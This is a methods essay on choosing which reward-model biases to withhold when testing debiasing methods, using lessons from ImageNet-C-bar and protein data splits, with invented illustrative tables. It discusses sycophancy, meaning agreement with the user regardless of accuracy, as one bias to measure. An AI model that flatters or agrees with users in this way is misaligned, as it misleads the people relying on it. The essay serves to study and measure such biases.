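In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that removing a test's exact alterations from the training data isn't enough to make the test held-out. They trained several classifiers, each with one type of alteration and none with motion blur, then tested them on motion-blurred images. Classifiers trained on geometric alterations did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained on color alterations did no better. The training procedure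 overlaid altered copies of each image, and slightly shifted copies look like a blur when overlaid.

To measure such resemblances, the researchers took a network trained without any of these special alterations and recorded the activations f̂(x) in its last hidden layer. They describe an alteration t by the average change it causes:

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ].

This is the same calculation as a difference-of-means direction in a reward model, except that the result isn't rescaled to length 1. The distance between a training method and a test distortion c is then

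d = min over sampled training alterations a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖.

The formula uses the nearest training alteration because a model can learn from rare examples. When the researchers trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise had almost disappeared from the mixture. Reward models can also learn a bias from a small share of their data. In one case, 0.7% of training pairs taught a reward model to favor bold text. A few training pairs that happen to contain the withheld bias could therefore spoil a held-out test.

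Smaller distances were associated with lower errors across 512 combinations of alterations. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 distortions, and brightness was among the exceptions.

Mintun and colleagues then created 30 new distortions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C, adjusting their severity so that the two sets were about equally hard for an ordinary classifier. They fixed the selection procedure before seeing how any training method performed. The table gives error rates on the original benchmark and on the new one, ImageNet-C-bar.

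| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement over ordinary training, original set | Improvement, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AugMix (blends several common alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (adds noise to square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet (changes the visual style) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
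| AutoAugment (uses a learned mix of alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian were almost tied on the original benchmark, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage on the new one. Among the seven training methods in the full comparison, it fell from fifth place to last. Classifiers that get their robustness mainly from other sources showed no consistent decline, so the new distortions don't seem to be harder in general.

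Despite this careful selection, one of the ten distortions, blue sample noise, resembles impulse noise, though the measured distance between them is large. Every training method did much better on blue sample noise than ordinary training did. Without this distortion and a checkerboard pattern, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2% and AutoAugment's 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. These two distortions therefore accounted for almost all of the apparent generalization of Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment.

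Distortions that look alike to people shouldn't be merged too readily. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found that training a network on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) didn't make it robust to uniform noise, or vice versa, even though both look like grain to a person. A reward model might likewise treat differently two kinds of padding that a reader finds equally empty.

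In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) divided an image classifier's accuracy under each deliberate attack by the accuracy of classifiers trained against that attack, because some attacks are harder to resist than others. The same adjustment would help with reward models. An 8-point reduction in a withheld bias is impressive if training directly against that bias achieves a 10-point reduction, but much less so if it achieves 40.

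Biologists who predict a protein's structure or function from its sequence often divide their data by similarity. They group proteins whose sequences match at more than, say, 30% of aligned positions, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. The threshold makes explicit what counts as "new", but two proteins whose similarity falls below it can still share an ancestor and a three-dimensional shape, so some tests withhold whole evolutionary families. Biases can present the same difficulty, because two that have little wording in common can still come from a single learned response.

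### Five levels of division

The table lists five proposed levels at which a withheld bias can differ from a trained one, with illustrative examples and the claim that a good result at each level would support.

| Level | Trained against | Withheld | Claim a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an edit | "It is worth saying that" | "Needless to say" | The method did more than learn particular phrases |
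| Measurable feature | Filler phrases | Repeated sentences | It covers another way of adding words without information |
| Group of features | Padding of all kinds | List markers and bold text | It reaches biases that look different on the page |
| Reason the feature was rewarded | Padding and lists, if annotators took both as signs of effort | Agreement, if annotators liked hearing their own views | It reaches biases that entered the preference data in another way |
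| Weakness of the reward model | Overrating surface features whatever the question | Failing to check an answer against the facts | It repairs a different kind of failure |

An evaluator can check the first two levels by reading the edited pairs, and the third by confirming that each edit leaves the other group's features unchanged. The last two involve causes that neither the text nor the annotators' choices reveal, but an experiment could provide some evidence. Annotators could compare the same pairs twice, once quickly and once with plenty of time. If their preference for padding shrinks while their preference for agreement persists, haste probably explains the preference for padding but not the one for agreement.

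Two biases can involve different groups of features but have the same origin. *RewardExplainer* found six likely biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. These are separate groups of features, but annotators may have rewarded both for sounding expert. If so, training against one and withholding the other would test whether the method generalizes to a new group of features, but not whether it works on biases with a different origin.

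To support a claim that a method works on unlisted biases, the held-out biases must at least involve a different group of features from the training biases. People who adopt such a method are worried about biases nobody thought of, and those are unlikely to be mostly rewordings of a bias in the training set. The claim would be stronger if the held-out biases also differed in their reasons or weaknesses. Those differences are hard to confirm, so they are more useful for choosing which biases to hold out than for showing that the choice was right.

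Finer divisions also make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. A method that passes tests on ten withheld filler phrases has passed only one test of a new kind of wording. Mintun and colleagues raise a similar concern about ImageNet-C, which they compare to a dataset with only 15 examples. They recommend two dissimilar sets of distortions, one for development and one for the final test. Published studies of reward models often cover five biases or fewer, so splitting them this way would leave few in each set, but a bias that a developer has used to choose settings is no longer fully withheld.

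### What to withhold after training against padding

A developer who trains a reward model on pairs in which the padded version always loses could hold out repetition, added examples, bullet lists, removed hedging or agreement with the user for testing. For each candidate, an evaluator can check whether its edits overlap with padding, whether the bias remains when length is fixed, whether the reward model represents the candidate and padding together, and whether correcting one changes the other.

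Repetition is a poor choice of held-out bias for a method trained against padding. Kim and colleagues' length edits add filler and redundant sentences under the same instruction, so the training pairs for padding may already contain repetition. Holding length constant doesn't separate padding from repetition, since both add words without information. None of the studies discussed here reports internal overlap or transfer between the two, but strong transfer would not be surprising. Repetition is better suited to testing whether the method handles a new form of padding.

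Added examples are a poor choice for a different reason. They often improve an answer, so a reward model that gives credit for a helpful example may be working properly. The evaluator should keep examples in the test to check for damage, confirming that replacing filler with a relevant example still raises the score after training. If it doesn't, the method has removed the model's response to detail along with its response to padding.

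Bullet lists are a reasonable choice for a held-out test if the edit only inserts markers, because the words and their order then stay the same. The evaluator needs prompts for which people don't prefer lists, since otherwise there may be no bias to reduce. There is little evidence on transfer. In *Patterning in Practice*, the link between a training pair's weight and its bullets disappeared among pairs of similar length, which suggests that a correction can act on length without acting on lists.

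Removed hedging is a useful bias to hold out because it makes the answer shorter. Training against padding lowers the scores of longer versions, so on its own it would tend to strengthen a preference for answers without hedges, much as the length penalty described earlier raised a language model's stated confidence. If a method trained on padding weakens that preference, a simple aversion to length can't explain the result. The developer should first remove phrases such as "all things considered" from the padding pairs, because they can act as hedges. The evaluator should also include pairs of equal length, such as "I'm quite sure" against "I'm not sure", to test how the reward model treats doubt separately from length.

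The edits that test for agreement with the user overlap least with those for other biases. Fein and colleagues add a guess to the user's message and leave the answers alone, so the answers' padding and length stay the same. But agreement also has the strongest published evidence of a link with length. Beigi and colleagues' correction for overlong responses reduced sycophancy almost as much as a correction trained on sycophancy. The link may reflect poor quality or a recognizable writer, as discussed earlier, but separate edits are not enough to show that agreement is a separate bias.

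Two measures of sycophancy can also relate differently to response length. In Lamparth and colleagues' personal-advice data, the endorsement labels and the separate verdicts agreed on 72.1% of responses, compared with about 51% expected by chance. When both measures were included in one statistical model, endorsement was associated with responses 128.7 characters shorter, and verdicts in the user's favor with responses 16.7 characters longer. If an evaluator withheld "sycophancy" without specifying the measure, readers couldn't tell whether the withheld bias was associated with shorter or longer responses.

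| Candidate | Overlap with padding edits | Bias with length fixed | Published evidence of a link | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | High | Hard to tell from other padding | None found | Test of a new form |
| Added examples | High if the training edits add facts | Often a proper response to information | Length directions may include detail | Check for damage |
| Bullet lists | Low if only markers change | Measurable | Weak evidence that a correction can separate them | Withheld family |
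| Removed hedging | Low once hedges are out of the padding | Measurable with equally long phrases | A length penalty raised stated confidence | Withheld family |
| Agreement with the user | None if only the user's message changes | Measurable, since answers stay the same | Strong, with other possible explanations | Withheld family, after an internal check |

If the developer can withhold only one bias, agreement with the user seems the best choice, unless a length correction inside this reward model already reduces it. Agreement looks different from padding, and annotators probably rewarded it for different reasons. A reward model also can't remove this bias by ignoring some feature of the answer's text, because the same answer may agree with one user and contradict another. If the length correction does reduce agreement, removed hedging and bullet lists are better choices.

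### Correcting only the trained feature

None of the studies discussed here uses a control designed to show how much of the improvement on withheld biases comes from the trained feature alone, but one can be built from existing methods. The evaluator applies the simplest available correction for padding, such as a penalty per word, to the original reward model, and sets its strength so that it reduces the padding bias as much as the full method does. The evaluator then measures the withheld biases under both methods. Any reduction in those biases that the simple correction also achieves is poor evidence that the full method generalizes.

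The figures below are invented and show the percentage of test pairs in which a reward model prefers the biased version. The hedging edits also change length, as they would in ordinary text.

| Bias | Original | Simple correction | Full method | Reduction from simple correction | Reduction from full method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding (trained) | 75% | 55% | 55% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
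| Repetition | 70% | 54% | 52% | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Bullet lists | 72% | 69% | 60% | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Removed hedging | 80% | 84% | 74% | −4 | 6 | 10 |
| Agreement | 65% | 64% | 56% | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Without the control, repetition would look like the best evidence of generalization and hedging like the worst. The simple correction accounts for 16 of the 18 points on repetition, or 89%. On hedging, it makes the bias worse, so the full method does 10 points better than the control, the largest difference in the table. The evaluator should report this difference as well as the share due to the simple correction, because the share has no clear meaning when the correction makes a bias worse.

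The differences need margins of error. For two independent measurements near 50%, each on 500 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference is about 6 points either way. The 2-point difference for repetition could then easily be due to chance, and the other three would be only modestly convincing. Scoring the same pairs under both corrections will usually narrow the interval.

The plain length penalty in the CIRM experiments was close to such a control, because it improved one reward model's results on paragraph breaks without counting the breaks.

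However, a length penalty subtracts the same amount from two answers of equal length, so it can't change which one the reward model prefers. On length-matched pairs, the control would reproduce none of the gain, even if the reward model used one internal feature for both padding and the withheld bias. The evaluator therefore needs a second simple correction that acts inside the model, such as projecting out a length direction or fine-tuning briefly on closely matched padding pairs.

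Results from Fein and colleagues show why the control's strength must be chosen carefully. They removed directions linked to low, medium and high confidence ratings, then measured how well the ratings a reward model preferred tracked its accuracy. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation was 0.350 without the correction, 0.353 at half strength and 0.129 at full strength. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, it rose from 0.182 to 0.328 at half strength and 0.386 at full strength, then fell to 0.008 at one and a half times full strength. If an evaluator used one strength for every model, the control would be too weak in some and destructive in others. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a range of partial corrections to see whether a harmful correction was merely too strong. Trying the same range would also let an evaluator match the control to the full method.

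The control may also strengthen the correlation between reward and length instead of weakening it. Fein and colleagues' length projection reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.611 to 0.067, but raised it from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which gives lower scores to wordy math answers. A withheld bias that favors longer text might therefore shrink in DeBERTa and grow in Skywork-Llama-8B.

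If the same language model wrote the padded training versions and the biased test versions, a reward model might also improve on a withheld bias by learning to mark down that language model's style. Fein and colleagues found that every reward model they tested had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, between its scores and how typical a text was of some particular language model. To test for this, the evaluator can train a separate reward model on pairs in which the original always beats a harmless paraphrase by the same writer. If that training reduces a withheld bias, the reduction can't come from learning about padding. Using a different writer for the test pairs would also help.

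If the simple correction reproduces most of the gain, the full method may still be worth using, for example because it might reduce accuracy less. But the result supports a claim about padding, and the developer should describe it that way.

### Reporting how new a family is

A test that labels each withheld family as new or not new is easy to run and to compare across papers. It also gives developers a fixed target, which makes it harder to blame a disappointing result on the choice of family afterwards. But the label depends on a cutoff, and moving the cutoff can completely change the results.

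The invented example below shows two methods tested on three withheld biases. Similarity is the absolute cosine between the direction of each withheld bias and that of the bias trained against. Gains are percentages of the gain from training directly against the withheld bias, an idea taken from Kang and colleagues.

| Similarity to the trained bias | Gain from method A | Gain from method B |
|---|---|---|
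| 0.7 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 60% |

Method A's average gain is 47% if all three biases count as new, 28% with a similarity cutoff of 0.5, and 10% with a cutoff of 0.2. Method B's average gains in the same three cases are 70%, 65% and 60%. A reader with the full table would see that method A's gain depends on similarity, whichever cutoff its developer preferred.

The measure of similarity can also be wrong, as it was for blue sample noise. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance failed there because impulse noise has bright pixels and blue sample noise has dark ones. The same error could occur with reward models. Adding a hedge and removing one move the activations in opposite directions, so the distance between the two edits is large even though projecting out a single direction removes both. An absolute cosine would count the two edits as identical, but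 it would miss other links, such as two biases with separate directions that a later layer combines, so an evaluator should also report the simple-correction control.

A developer could also try several measures of similarity and report the one that makes a withheld family look most distant. Mintun and colleagues avoided this by fixing their procedure in advance and using a network that none of the tested methods had trained. For a reward model, the evaluator should likewise choose the measure before seeing the gains and compute directions in the original, uncorrected model.

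On balance, reporting the degree of similarity is more informative. A benchmark that needs a single result can still set a cutoff in advance, and readers who disagree with it can use the reported degrees to apply their own. To interpret these degrees, evaluators also need the reference values for the cosine described earlier. Where those values are missing, they can at least rank the withheld biases from most to least similar and show whether the gain shrinks as similarity decreases.

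### Whether a division holds elsewhere

Mintun and colleagues got similar results when they used a differently designed network in their distance measure. Reward models seem less consistent. Factual and opinion sycophancy had nearly the same direction in one language model and unrelated directions in another, so an evaluator could reasonably treat them as one family in the first model and two in the second.

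*RewardExplainer* offers limited evidence that a list of biases found in one reward model can apply to others. It identified six likely biases by examining 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, then used them to correct that model and two others. All three improved on two tests of bias, with the clearest gains in RM-Mistral-7B and FsfairX. The biases therefore seem relevant beyond RM-Mistral-7B, but this doesn't show that the boundaries between them were the same in all three models.

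The type of prompt can affect a bias as much as the choice of reward model does. Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models. After Huang and colleagues' length correction, four of them favored shorter responses to the same general instruction, but all five favored longer responses on grade-school math. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correction changed the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.065 to −0.138 on general instructions and from −0.005 to 0.134 on math.

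This could reverse the result of a held-out test. If an evaluator held out the removed-hedging bias, whose biased version is shorter, the length correction would tend to make that bias look worse on the general instructions and better on math. Neither result would be much evidence of whether the reward model responds separately to length and doubt. Testing on both sets of prompts would reveal the disagreement, and using phrases of equal length would remove most of it.

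The source of the preference data can have a similar effect. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a length correction fitted to people's choices may relate to sycophancy differently from one fitted to a language model's choices. They recommend repeating the analysis with at least two sources of preference data.

A practical minimum would be to repeat the simple-correction control on reward models from at least two unrelated base models, with two sets of prompts for each. Fein and colleagues' five reward models would count as fewer than five independent tests, because three share a training pipeline. The developer can call a withheld bias a separate family without much qualification if it passes in every case, but should name the models if it passes in only some. Evaluators could still share a benchmark of edited pairs, as long as each checks which biases are separate in the reward model being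 tested.
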